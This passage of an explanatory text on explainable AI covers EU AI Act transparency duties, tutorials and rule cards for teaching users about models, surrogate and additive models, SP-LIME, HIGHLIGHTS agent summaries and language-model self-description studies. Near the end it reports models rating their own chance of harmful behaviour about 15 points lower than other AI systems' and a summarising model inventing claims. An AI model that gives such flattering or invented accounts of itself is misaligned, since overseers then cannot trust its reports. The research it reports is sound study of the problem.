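Article 13 concerns the system as a whole. It requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions describing the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. A bank that bought its loan model could learn from these instructions that the scores are unreliable for the self-employed.

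In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it updated this October, one reason was that the necessary technical standards weren't ready. The provisions now stand as follows:

| Provision | Who receives the information | Scope | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person an automated decision affects | General procedure, explained through her own data | May 2018 |
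| AI Act, Article 86 | The person a decision affects | Mainly the single decision | 2 August 2026, with doubts about its effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation that uses the system | Mainly the whole system | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The amendment leaves it unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The European Commission's *Article 86* page lists the article among the Act's remedies, which are not in the postponed chapter. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today might be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. And if a bank puts its model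 into service before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will cover it only if someone later changes its design significantly.

The amendment also gave some auditors more power. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises certain AI systems, can now order companies to give it access to those systems and explain them. This power mainly covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms. Exceptions include some systems provided by banks.

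The loan officer has gained less. The original Act required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who use AI knew enough about it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, organisations now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A bank that designs its explanations around duties that courts can enforce today would therefore start with the applicant's letter, and could leave the officer's guide to the model until the end of 2027.

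## Teaching people how a system works

The bank can write its officers a guide to the loan model without waiting for the law. The simplest guide would be a few pages of description. The critics of XAI recommend something closer to a training course, in which an officer predicts the model's scores for a set of cases, finds out where she was wrong and tries again.

### Lessons from tutoring systems

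Researchers have worked on teaching programs for decades, and they learned early that these programs need information about the learner. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, write that an effective tutoring system needs a model of the subject, the task, the AI and the learner's beliefs about the task. SHAP has no model of the learner. It gives the same chart to an officer who thinks a higher income always raises the score and to one who knows that the self-employed are an exception. A tutor who knew of the first officer's mistake would show her a self-employed applicant who earns 80 and scores 0.2.

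Knowing what a learner believes also helps a tutor decide what to teach next. The officer could start with salaried applicants, whose scores follow one simple rule, and then move on to the self-employed. After that, she could get a mix of both and have to work out which rule applies to each person. According to Hoffman and colleagues, a good tutor also gets people to compare cases and helps them combine pieces of knowledge into a general picture.

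DARPA's programme started from a simpler idea of explanation, in which the system generates an explanation, the user receives and understands it, and her performance improves. Hoffman and colleagues call this "spoon feeding" because it leaves out self-explanation, the work the user does between receiving an explanation and understanding it. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues described how students who study worked examples turn them into their own rules, with conditions for when each rule applies. Students can use these rules on new problems, which is hard to do with remembered examples alone.

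The rules people invent can also be wrong, as the lenders' were in Chromik and colleagues' study. A tutorial therefore has to let people form their own rules and then quickly show them which ones fail. It can do both by asking people for a prediction and then revealing the answer.

### How to build a cognitive tutorial

In 2011, Shane Mueller and Gary Klein argued that people should learn about intelligent software through experience. Users would try a tool, watch it succeed and fail, and above all learn its boundary conditions. Mueller and colleagues note that this kind of guide is meant to give users a global understanding, but does so through cases and local explanations.

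The *cognitive tutorial*, which the group developed during DARPA's programme, builds on this. For the loan model with two rules, an author might work as follows:

1. She looks for the boundary conditions. She compares scores across types of applicant, asks officers which ones surprised them, and notices that income works in reverse for the self-employed.
2. She looks for likely misconceptions. Most officers will assume that a high income counts in everyone's favour, because it does when they judge applicants themselves.
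3. She chooses cases. A salaried applicant who earns 80 and scores 0.8 fits what officers expect. A self-employed applicant with the same income and a score of 0.2 is the contrast. A carpenter who scored 0.2, got a loan anyway and repaid it shows the model failing.
4. She asks for predictions. An officer guesses the score of a self-employed applicant who earns 20, and learns that it is 0.8.
5. She tests the officer on applicants who weren't in the lesson.

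Mueller and colleagues advise authors to decide what people should learn before looking for contrasts that teach it. They warn that randomly chosen examples may not help. Ten random files from the bank, for example, might all belong to salaried people.

### Rules for a program that reads digits

*Explicit Rule Learning* (Linja, 2023) tested one kind of cognitive tutorial in five experiments with students. It is a doctoral thesis that Mueller supervised, so the evidence comes from Mueller's own group. In the first four experiments, students predicted how a program would read handwritten digits, including those it would misread.

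The program was part of the Discovery platform, a tool for exploring a classifier's cases. Mueller and colleagues list the platform among the "non-algorithms" that can add to or replace computed explanations. Someone who browses the cases may notice which 4s the classifier mistakes for 9s without knowing anything about how it works. But she has to decide what to look at and what to conclude.

Linja did this part for the students. She compared 4s that the program had read correctly with 4s it had read as 9s, and saw that the misread ones often had closed tops. She found about twenty such patterns across four digits. She checked each pattern on 100 digits that had the feature and 100 that didn't, then turned the two strongest patterns for each digit into rules.

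One rule was that the program often reads a 0 as a 6 if the writer left the circle open. Students saw it on a one-page *rule card*, with pictures of cases that fit the rule and cases that didn't, and how often the rule held. The card also said this may be because an open 0 looks more like the 6s the program had learned from. Students then practised on more digits. After each prediction, they found out whether they were right and how the rule applied.

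The first experiment used examples without rules. After seeing only digits that the program had read correctly, students predicted 51% of its answers, and after seeing only its mistakes they predicted 56%. Guessing would give 50%, so the mistakes taught them a little more than the successes, but neither taught them much. The next three experiments gave these results:

| Training | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
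|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Examples only | 69% | 81% | not tested |
| Rule card only | not tested | not tested | 85% |
| Practice only | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Rule card and practice | 73% | 92% | 91% |

Between 45 and 58 students took part in each experiment, and each student had a different kind of training for each digit. The full tutorial was clearly better than either examples or no training, but in the last experiment it wasn't significantly better than practice alone.

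The scores above 90% probably depended partly on which digits were in the test. Even untrained students improved from 65% in the second experiment to 73% in the third, because Linja had removed every digit to which more than one rule could apply. By her counts, the program read 78 of 100 open 0s as 6s and 60 of 100 closed 0s as 0s. Someone who predicted a 6 for every open 0 and a 0 for every closed one would be right 138 times out of 200, or 69%. Other rules may have been more reliable, but students could hardly have scored over 90% unless the test also contained few exceptions. The experiments show that people can learn rules like these in a short session and apply them to cases that fit, but they would presumably do worse on digits that had not been selected this way.

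Linja also picked digits so that the program read only half of them correctly, compared with 89% normally. That makes it easier to measure learning. In ordinary use, someone who always predicted that the program would be right would score 89% without any lesson, so a rule is useful only if it helps them spot some of the 11% that the program gets wrong.

Linja counts the rules as global explanations and the examples as local ones, and takes the second experiment as support for teaching people globally. But the experiment doesn't cleanly compare the two. Students who got only examples never made predictions or received feedback, while those in the "practice only" condition still learned the rule because the feedback explained it. Comparing the rule card alone with examples would have been fair, but the two never appeared in the same experiment. Their scores, 85% in one and 81% in the other,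 are fairly close. Much of the tutorial's advantage over examples may therefore come from practice with feedback.

### Tutorials on fake reviews

A tutorial can also teach people to do the AI's task themselves. In the 2020 study *Why is "Chicago" deceptive?*, Vivian Lai, Han Liu and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Beforehand, some studied guidelines drawn from scientific papers, while others studied reviews that an algorithm had picked from a model's training data, with explanations of what gave the fakes away.

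In large randomised experiments, the tutorials made people better at spotting fakes, whether or not the model also helped them during the task. Tutorials based on a simple model helped more than those based on a deep neural network, even though the network was better at detecting fakes. People could presumably remember and use a few plain signs more easily than the network's subtler ones.

The study measured how well people judged reviews, not how well they could predict what the model would do. Judging reviews well could be enough for a moderator who makes the final decision, but someone supervising a system that acts on its own needs to know when to step in.

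### Drivers who explain a car to one another

A system's users together see far more of its behaviour than any tutorial author could. *Collaborative Explainable AI* (Mamun, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) presents a way to generate explanations without an algorithm, by having users explain the system to one another. Users can report what the system did, guess why, and suggest workarounds.

Linja's fifth experiment used explanations of this kind from Tesla drivers. In October 2021, Tesla gave a limited number of drivers a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which steers and brakes but requires a driver to watch it and take over when needed. Linja and two colleagues had collected 273 statements that drivers posted online about the car's unexpected behaviour in the first six weeks. Lane use was the most common subject, with 71 statements, followed by unexpected stopping or slowing, with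 43.

Posts like these describe what a system does badly, which its manufacturer has little interest in advertising. But people post about what surprised them, so the counts don't show how often the car does each thing. Linja would have had to test a Tesla on many roads to measure that. Her rule cards therefore showed a red, yellow or green traffic light where the digit cards had given a percentage.

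One card warned that on a residential road without painted lines, the car will probably drive down the middle, partly in the path of oncoming traffic. It suggested that the car was treating the kerbs as the edges of its lane. The warning came from drivers' reports, but the reason was a guess that nobody had checked against the software. In that respect, the explanation resembles the reconstructed explanations of expert systems. A driver who believed it might expect the car to keep to its own side wherever there are painted lines, which would be dangerous if the real cause were something else.

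Linja wrote four rules, two about lanes and two about hesitation at junctions. Each of 47 students, all licensed drivers, learned two of them and was tested on all four. They watched short clips that froze at a critical moment and wrote down what they thought the car would do next. Their scores were 30% higher with training than without it. The clips again illustrated the four rules, so the result doesn't show how well students would have anticipated the car's other mistakes. They also took the test straight after the lesson, so it is unclear how much they would have remembered a month later.

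Students' average trust rating fell from 3.07 at the start to 2.87 after training and 2.70 after the test. Linja suggests that trust may need to recover, and that seeing more of the car's successes could help. But these students had just learned that the car sometimes drives towards oncoming traffic, and the group itself counts justified mistrust as a good result. Some of the fall may have come from the test itself, since several students said they were surprised by questions on rules they hadn't studied.

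Of 13 students Linja interviewed, five said the lesson made them less likely to buy such a car, four said it made them more likely, and four said it made no difference. A company that expects to lose customers by teaching them about failures may prefer to explain single decisions.

### The Self-Explanation Scorecard

The group also produced a checklist for developers, the *Self-Explanation Scorecard*. It ranks explanations by the kind of reasoning they help a user to do. Mueller and colleagues set out eight levels in their 2021 paper, and the loan model can illustrate each of them:

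| Level | What the user gets | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Null | No explanation | A score |
| 2. Features | Parts of the input that the AI analysed | Income and job type, highlighted |
| 3. Successes | Cases the AI got right | A salaried applicant with a high score who repaid |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how the AI works | "The model estimates the chance of default from past loans" |
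| 5. AI reasoning | The logic behind its choices | The two rules about income |
| 6. Failures | Cases the AI got wrong | The carpenter who scored 0.2 and repaid |
| 7. Comparisons | Contrasts between cases, or between versions of one case | The same file, scored as salaried and as self-employed |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | Reasons for the mistakes, or a chance to cause mistakes and work out why they happen | "The bank had lent to few self-employed people, so the model learned a false pattern" |

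A general description of the mechanism comes fourth, below failures, comparisons and diagnoses, so the critics evidently don't think it is enough to tell people how a system works. The description in the table is accurate and covers every applicant, but an officer who reads it won't know to distrust a carpenter's score. One well-chosen failure would teach her that, provided she understood that it was typical of many others.

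Mueller and colleagues claim only that explanations from higher levels generally give people more relevant information for making sense of a system, not that they always work better than explanations from lower levels. Linja's first experiment supports their ordering of failures and successes, though the difference was only five percentage points. There is little direct evidence for the rest of the order.

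Hoffman and colleagues reordered the levels in their 2023 version, which has seven above "null". They dropped the level for mechanisms and suggested that researchers describe mechanisms in the instructions people receive at the start. They moved failures below AI reasoning. They also added two levels at the top, one for systems that let users explore how changes would affect the output and one for systems that improve in response to users' feedback. By then they had become wary of the distinction between local and global explanations, calling it convenient but "seductive".

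They tried the new version on 34 XAI systems and scored each one by the highest level that any part of its explanation reached. In their list of scores, nine systems scored at the lowest level above null, which covers explanations such as heat maps and lists of features. Fourteen reached one of the top two levels, although the paper's conclusion counts 11 reports there. No system received its score for diagnosing its own failures.

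Some of the high scores are hard to accept as a measure of how much people can learn. One loan system reached level 6 because it could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of $45,000. Another reached only level 4, although it printed three conditions for a good application, including a minimum for an outside agency's risk rating. An officer would learn more about other applicants from the three conditions. Hoffman and colleagues reply to doubts about counterfactuals by arguing that they show people that they can explore further and how to do so. This is true if the officer can then try other incomes herself, but a refusal letter with one counterfactual doesn't let her do that.

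Hoffman and colleagues admit they don't know whether higher levels lead to better mental models. Researchers could find out by testing users, but they rarely do. Of the 165 reports the team started from, only 11 described methods and results from experiments with human participants.

### What a tutorial costs

Good teaching takes a lot of preparation. *Designing Teachable Systems for Intelligent Tutor Authoring* (Gupta and MacLellan, 2021) reports that a tutoring system typically takes 200 to 300 hours of developer time for each hour of instruction. *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (2024) repeats the estimate for established methods and adds that every tutor needs a new expert model to judge what learners do. Both papers take the figure from earlier research.

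Whether this is too much preparation depends on how many people need the lesson. If a bank spends 250 hours preparing a one-hour course for 500 loan officers, that is half an hour per officer, less than the hour each officer spends taking it. For a credit union with five officers, the same course would take 50 hours of preparation per officer.

Rule cards are cheaper to make. Linja prepared the Tesla material in under six weeks, without access to a car or to Tesla's code. The cards are cheaper partly because they don't include a model of the learner, so everyone gets the same lesson, whatever they already believe. An author can partly make up for this by guessing the most common misconceptions in advance.

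Tutorials also go out of date. Linja offers sample rules for several well-known products, and one for ChatGPT is that it has access to information only up to a certain date. ChatGPT can now search the web, so a user who followed that rule might reject a correct answer about last week's news. An outdated rule can be worse than none, because the user learned it from a source she had reason to trust.

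Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a chapter of design guidance, advises designers to prepare users for changes in an AI system. Linja proposes a special card for updates that shows the old behaviour beside the new, so that experienced users can unlearn what they knew. She thinks such revisions take little work. That is probably true for the digit program, because the author could run the new version on digits she has already sorted into open and closed, though she would still have to look for new kinds of mistake.

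A guide is harder to keep up to date when the knowledge in it comes from experience. After an update to the car, drivers have to run into the new problems and write about them first, so there is no guide in the first weeks, when drivers need one most. The bank could find out in an afternoon how a retrained model scores carpenters, but it would take years to learn which of them repay. If the bank retrained the model every few months, it would struggle to keep even the description of the scoring up to date by hand, which is a good reason to have software search for the rules.

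## Computed summaries of a whole model

The bank can run a retrained model on as many applicants as it likes, real or invented, so software can produce a new summary soon after every update. The summary might be a short list of rules, a handful of cases or a paragraph of text. The bank needs to know what each kind of summary leaves out.

### Trees and rules that imitate a model

A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that developers fit to imitate a complex one so that people can read it. Ma gives decision trees, which reach an output through a series of questions, and rule sets as typical choices. To make a tree for the loan model, a developer would go through these steps:

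1. She collects a large number of applicants' files. She doesn't need to know who repaid.
2. She runs the files through the loan model and records which applicants it approves.
3. Software finds the question that best separates the approved applicants from the refused ones, then splits each of the two groups in the same way.
4. She stops the splitting when the tree is as big as she thinks people can read.
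5. She compares the tree's outputs with the model's on files she had held back.

Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "If the applicant is salaried and earns more than 50, approve." Other methods search for a set of rules without a tree. Bo and colleagues point out that two of these rules may apply to the same applicant, so developers have to add a tie-breaker or order the rules by priority.

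LIME also fits a simple imitation, but only around one input. A surrogate has to imitate the model everywhere, and developers usually measure how well it does so by its *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the two agree:

fidelity = (number of inputs x for which g(x) = f(x)) / N

Here f is the model, g is the surrogate and N is the number of inputs tested. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the model, not how accurate either one is. If the model wrongly refuses a loan to a carpenter who would have repaid it, a faithful surrogate refuses him too.

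### How a 90% faithful summary can fail

Suppose the developer tests her tree on 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 are salaried and 100 self-employed. Half of each group earns 80 and half earns 20. The model approves anyone who scores above 0.5, which means the 450 salaried people who earn 80 and the 50 self-employed people who earn 20. If she limits the tree to one question, the software will choose income, and the tree will approve everyone who earns more than 50.

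| Group | Applicants | Tree and model agree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Self-employed | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

All 100 errors are about the self-employed, and the summary is certain to be wrong about the self-employed carpenter applying for a loan. A loan officer who hears that the summary is 90% faithful will probably assume that it has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about him.

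Adding a question about job type would make the tree agree with the model on all 1,000 applicants. But developers often set a minimum number of cases per branch to avoid rules based on a few flukes. The new branches for the self-employed would hold 50 people each, so a minimum of 100 would prevent the tree from including the question. Small groups are the most likely to disappear from a summary in this way, and they are also the groups a model has had the least data to learn from.

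Reporting fidelity separately for each group would expose the problem, but only if somebody thinks of the right groups. The developer could instead list the 100 applicants for whom the tree and the model give different results and look for what those applicants have in common.

A summary with high fidelity may also be uninformative. If a model approves 95% of applicants, the summary "It approves everyone" is 95% faithful. A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different factors. Suppose nearly everyone in a poor district has a short credit history. A tree that uses only credit history could match the outputs of a model that lowers applicants' scores because of their address, and an auditor who relied on the tree would miss the discrimination.

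### Models that people can read directly

Developers can avoid imitation altogether by making the decisions with a model that people can read. Small trees and short linear models are examples. A more flexible one is the generalised additive model, which has one curve for each feature:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The x's are an applicant's features, b is a constant, and each f is a curve learned in training. The bank could print the curves as charts. An officer would look up how much each feature, such as the applicant's income or debts, adds to the score, and add up the results. Unlike the straight lines of a linear model, the curve for income could rise steeply at first and then level off.

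Forty charts are still a lot to read. Bo and colleagues describe a method, COGAM, that smooths some curves and replaces others with straight lines to limit how much a reader has to take in.

The formula gives income the same effect whatever the applicant's job, so a purely additive model can't reproduce the loan model's reversal. If the developer fitted one to the scores of the 1,000 applicants, it would give 0.74 to everyone who earns 80, including the self-employed people who score 0.2 in the loan model. She could add a chart for income and job type together, but a real model may have hundreds of pairs of features that interact like this.

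This limitation might help the bank if the loan model learned the reversal by accident from a few self-employed borrowers, because an additive model would not have made that mistake. If the reversal is real, the additive model will be less accurate.

Bo and colleagues compared simple linear models with random forests and found that choosing the readable linear model lost much more accuracy on some tasks than on others. For house prices, the linear model was off by $145,000 on average and the forest by $132,500, a difference many people would tolerate for a readable formula. For heart disease, the linear model was right about 70% of the time and the forest about 85%, a gap few hospitals would accept.

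### A general rule with exceptions

Incremental XAI, Bo and colleagues' own method, is meant to ease the trade-off between how well an explanation fits and how much a reader has to remember. It gives a rule for typical cases and then only the differences for unusual ones. For an unusual case, the explanation estimates the model's output as

ŷ = Σ (wᵣ + Δwᵣ) xᵣ

The sum runs over the features. Here xᵣ is the value of feature r, wᵣ is how much each unit of it adds in a typical case, and Δwᵣ is the adjustment for unusual cases. In the house-price example, the software divided houses at 2,500 square feet. An extra thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house and another $120,000 to that of a larger one.

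To find the numbers, the software minimises

Σ (ŷₖ − yₖ)² + λ Σ |Δwᵣ|

where yₖ is the model's price for house k and ŷₖ is the explanation's estimate of it. The second term is a penalty on adjustments, and the developer sets its strength, λ. An adjustment stays at zero unless it improves the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty, so readers have fewer exceptions to learn.

The next table shows the average gap between each kind of explanation and the model it explained.

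| Explanation | House prices | Heart-disease risk |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for every case | $68,400 | 18.2 points |
| A general rule with exceptions | $53,800 | 15.7 points |
| Separate rules for two groups | $48,500 | 15.5 points |
| A LIME explanation for each case | $32,400 | 8.9 points |

Bo and colleagues then gave 160 people one of these four kinds of explanation. For each of 30 houses, people guessed the price the model would give, guessed again with the explanation in front of them, and then saw the answer. On the first guess, when they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier houses, people who had studied the single rule were off by about $270,000 on average, compared with about $173,000 for the others. For larger houses, people's errors were about $105,000 smaller with either of the grouped explanations than with LIME's.

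This is one of the better tests of the critics' third premise, because all the participants did the same task. People learned less from the crudest global explanation than from local ones, but they learned more about unusual cases from a slightly longer global explanation.

The evidence for teaching by exceptions is weaker. People who learned a general rule with exceptions took about 47 seconds per house, compared with 56 for those who learned two separate rules. But they didn't predict the model significantly better or remember significantly more. Most of the benefit seems to have come from dividing the houses into two groups. The task was also hard. Another 336 people failed the screening questions about how to use the explanations, and even the better groups' first guesses were off by nearly 30% of the average price.

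### A few cases that stand for the rest

LIME's inventors proposed a way to summarise a model without fitting a new one. Their method, SP-LIME, chooses a few cases that together cover the features that matter most, and shows the user LIME's explanation of each. It has four steps:

1. Run LIME on a large set of cases. Call the weight of feature j in the explanation of case i Wᵢⱼ.
2. Calculate each feature's overall importance. For text this is Iⱼ = √(Σ |Wᵢⱼ|), where the sum runs over all the cases.
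3. Choose the case whose explanation contains the most important features, measured by their total importance.
4. Add whichever case contributes the most importance from features not yet covered, and repeat until there are as many cases as the user has patience for.

Choosing cases one at a time always achieves at least 63% of the best possible set's coverage.

To test the method, its inventors asked people online to choose between two versions of the newsgroup classifier, the original and one trained without many of the irrelevant words, such as "Posting". The original was more accurate on held-out test posts (94% against 89%) but much less accurate on websites about religion and atheism (57% against 69%). People saw six posts, each with an explanation of six words. They were generally good at picking the version that would do better on the websites, and they picked it more often when SP-LIME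 had chosen the posts than when the posts were chosen at random.

SP-LIME works less well for the loan model. If LIME's explanation of a salaried applicant includes both income and job type, that one case covers every feature, and no other applicant can add to the coverage. The calculation also drops the sign of each weight, so a self-employed applicant whose income counts against him adds nothing to the coverage either. The method suits text because different documents contain different words. With only a few features, it would be better to choose cases whose explanations weight the same feature differently.

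### Naming what an image classifier looks at

A surrogate tree needs features that people have words for, and an image classifier starts from pixels. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, had people supply the words for a network that recognises birds:

1. For each species, the researchers trained a small add-on network to reproduce the original's score from five internal features instead of 4,096.
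2. For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of features that supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species.
3. They highlighted the part of the photograph that each of these features responded to.
4. A person sorted the highlighted regions into groups and named them, for example "eye" or "closed wing".
5. The researchers counted how often each combination of names occurred.

The result is a table of the classifier's usual reasons. In one person's version, the eye alone accounted for 88% of the photographs of the black-capped vireo, while no combination accounted for more than a quarter of those of the crested auklet. The vireo has a red eye with a bold white ring around it, so the eye may be a sensible thing to look for. A developer who worries that the classifier relies on it too much could find out more by testing the classifier on vireos that face away from the camera.

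Five people did the sorting, for 12 species. For most species, they left roughly 20% to 40% of the highlighted regions unnamed, often because the highlight fell on the background or the edge of the picture. Most of the five people could name every region in fewer than half of the photographs, although they could usually name at least one. The unnamed regions are still useful, since a classifier that responds to the edge of a picture may have learned something it shouldn't have.

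The summary depends somewhat on who makes it. When the researchers matched each of one person's groups to a single group from another person, the two people agreed on 78% of the regions both had named. Agreement rose to 91% when one group could match several, such as "wing" matching both "open wing" and "closed wing". A later study by the same team, *User-Guided Global Explanations for Deep Image Recognition* (2021), again found significant agreement on two recognition tasks.

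Newer methods need less human work. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) presents software that divides a photograph into segments, finds a similar photograph whose parts already have labels, and copies the labels across. It then works out which parts each prediction depends on and searches for a short rule that covers the whole dataset. *GLARE* (2026) lets users ask questions in plain language, such as why a classifier confuses two kinds of object. It finds the relevant explanations of single images, combines them into an answer, and shows some of the images as evidence. Both methods build global explanations from local ones, so mistakes in the local explanations can end up in the global ones.

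### Clips of an agent's important moments

People who want to know how a game-playing agent behaves could watch it play, but most of what they saw would be routine. Strategy summaries, which did well against clips of typical play in the Pacman experiments, leave the routine moments out. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score the importance of a situation as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

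Here s is the situation and a is an action the agent could take. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of its total future reward if it takes a and then carries on as usual. The maximum and minimum are over all available actions, so I(s) is the difference in estimated reward between the best action and the worst. For a self-driving car, I(s) would be small at a junction where every turn leads to a similar arrival time, and large at a motorway exit where missing the turn would cause a long delay.

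To make a summary, their software does the following:

1. It runs the agent through 50 games and calculates I(s) at every step.
2. It keeps the five highest-scoring situations, dropping the lowest whenever a better one turns up.
3. It saves a clip of 40 steps around each, including the ten steps that follow it, and leaves a gap between clips so that they don't overlap.

The five clips can be very similar. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces the old one if the new one scores higher. People shown these more varied clips were better at telling apart two agents of similar skill.

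The formula sometimes picks out situations that aren't worth showing. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a Pacman agent next to a piece of food. The score is high because moving away would be much worse than eating, but the right move is obvious. Septon and colleagues subtracted the second-best value instead of the worst. If three moves are worth 50, 48 and −100, the original score is 150 and theirs is 2. Their version ignores blunders that the agent would never make, but it may also leave out a dangerous situation if the agent had two good ways out of it.

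The score comes from the agent's own estimates, which Amir and Amir acknowledge is a more serious weakness. A badly trained agent may expect about the same reward whether or not it turns towards a ghost. That situation then gets a low score and is left out of the summary, although a user would want to know about it. The clips also don't show how often the situations in them arise, so a viewer may give too much weight to one dramatic mistake.

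### Descriptions in words

People who watch clips of an agent have to find the pattern in its behaviour themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to find it. Their software recorded 50 runs of an agent in a simple grid world, turned each observation and action into a sentence, and gave the whole record to GPT-4 Turbo to summarise. One summary described an agent that followed the wall on its right and reacted only to nearby objects.

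Six graduate students who train such agents checked the summaries against their own. On average, the language model's summaries covered 81% of the points the students made, and the students judged 82% of the model's points to be correct, counting partial matches as half. A few claims were apparently invented. For example, one summary stated that an agent "frequently checks for walls", but none of the three students who assessed that agent saw any sign of this.

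In a study with 192 people, about three quarters thought the text summaries were better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary to a video of the right agent, the results for text and clips did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. People who had text were significantly more confident on one question. Some participants praised the text for explaining why the agent acted as it did, but the language model was given only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons in the text were guesses.

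A chat model is much harder to summarise, because people can ask it about anything. It may be easier to describe how it differs from another model. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method in which one language model reads two models' answers to the same prompts and describes possible differences between the models. A separate model then uses each description to guess which of the two wrote some new answers. The method keeps a description only if these guesses are reliably more accurate than chance.

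This would suit a bank that has just updated its chat model and wants to know what changed. The statements that passed the test mostly held up on other kinds of prompt, though somewhat less well. A statement can still pass because it combines several differences, and the test can't reveal a change in how the model treats carpenters if no prompt mentions carpenters.

The bank could also ask the model to describe itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such descriptions on 12 model versions from six companies. One of their nine evaluations measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, across many school and university subjects. They then had the model predict its own rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates across all nine evaluations, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

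| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models did at least as well when they weren't answering about themselves. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Showing a model its own past results raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model that read the same results reached 0.28. So a bank that wants a description of its chat model should probably have another model write it from test records.

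Researchers have tried training models to report on themselves more accurately. They check the reports by giving a model a known quirk and seeing whether it describes the quirk. The grading can be generous. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), an AI judge reads five predictions and passes the set if any one would help a reader recognise the behaviour. That is reasonable for an investigator who can follow up five leads, but an ordinary user wouldn't know which of the five to believe. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a stricter procedure in which the judge extracts a single claim from each report. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour can improve its predictions about that behaviour but also changes the behaviour, so the model may end up describing what it used to do.

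Researchers can also check whether a description helps a reader predict the model's next answers, as they do with a model's stated reasons. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that when the reader is another language model, it can predict well without using the description, since it may already know how chat models tend to behave. Researchers can detect this by giving some of the readers a false description. If those readers predict just as well, the true description didn't help. Loan officers don't have this background knowledge, so the bank would also have to test the description on them.
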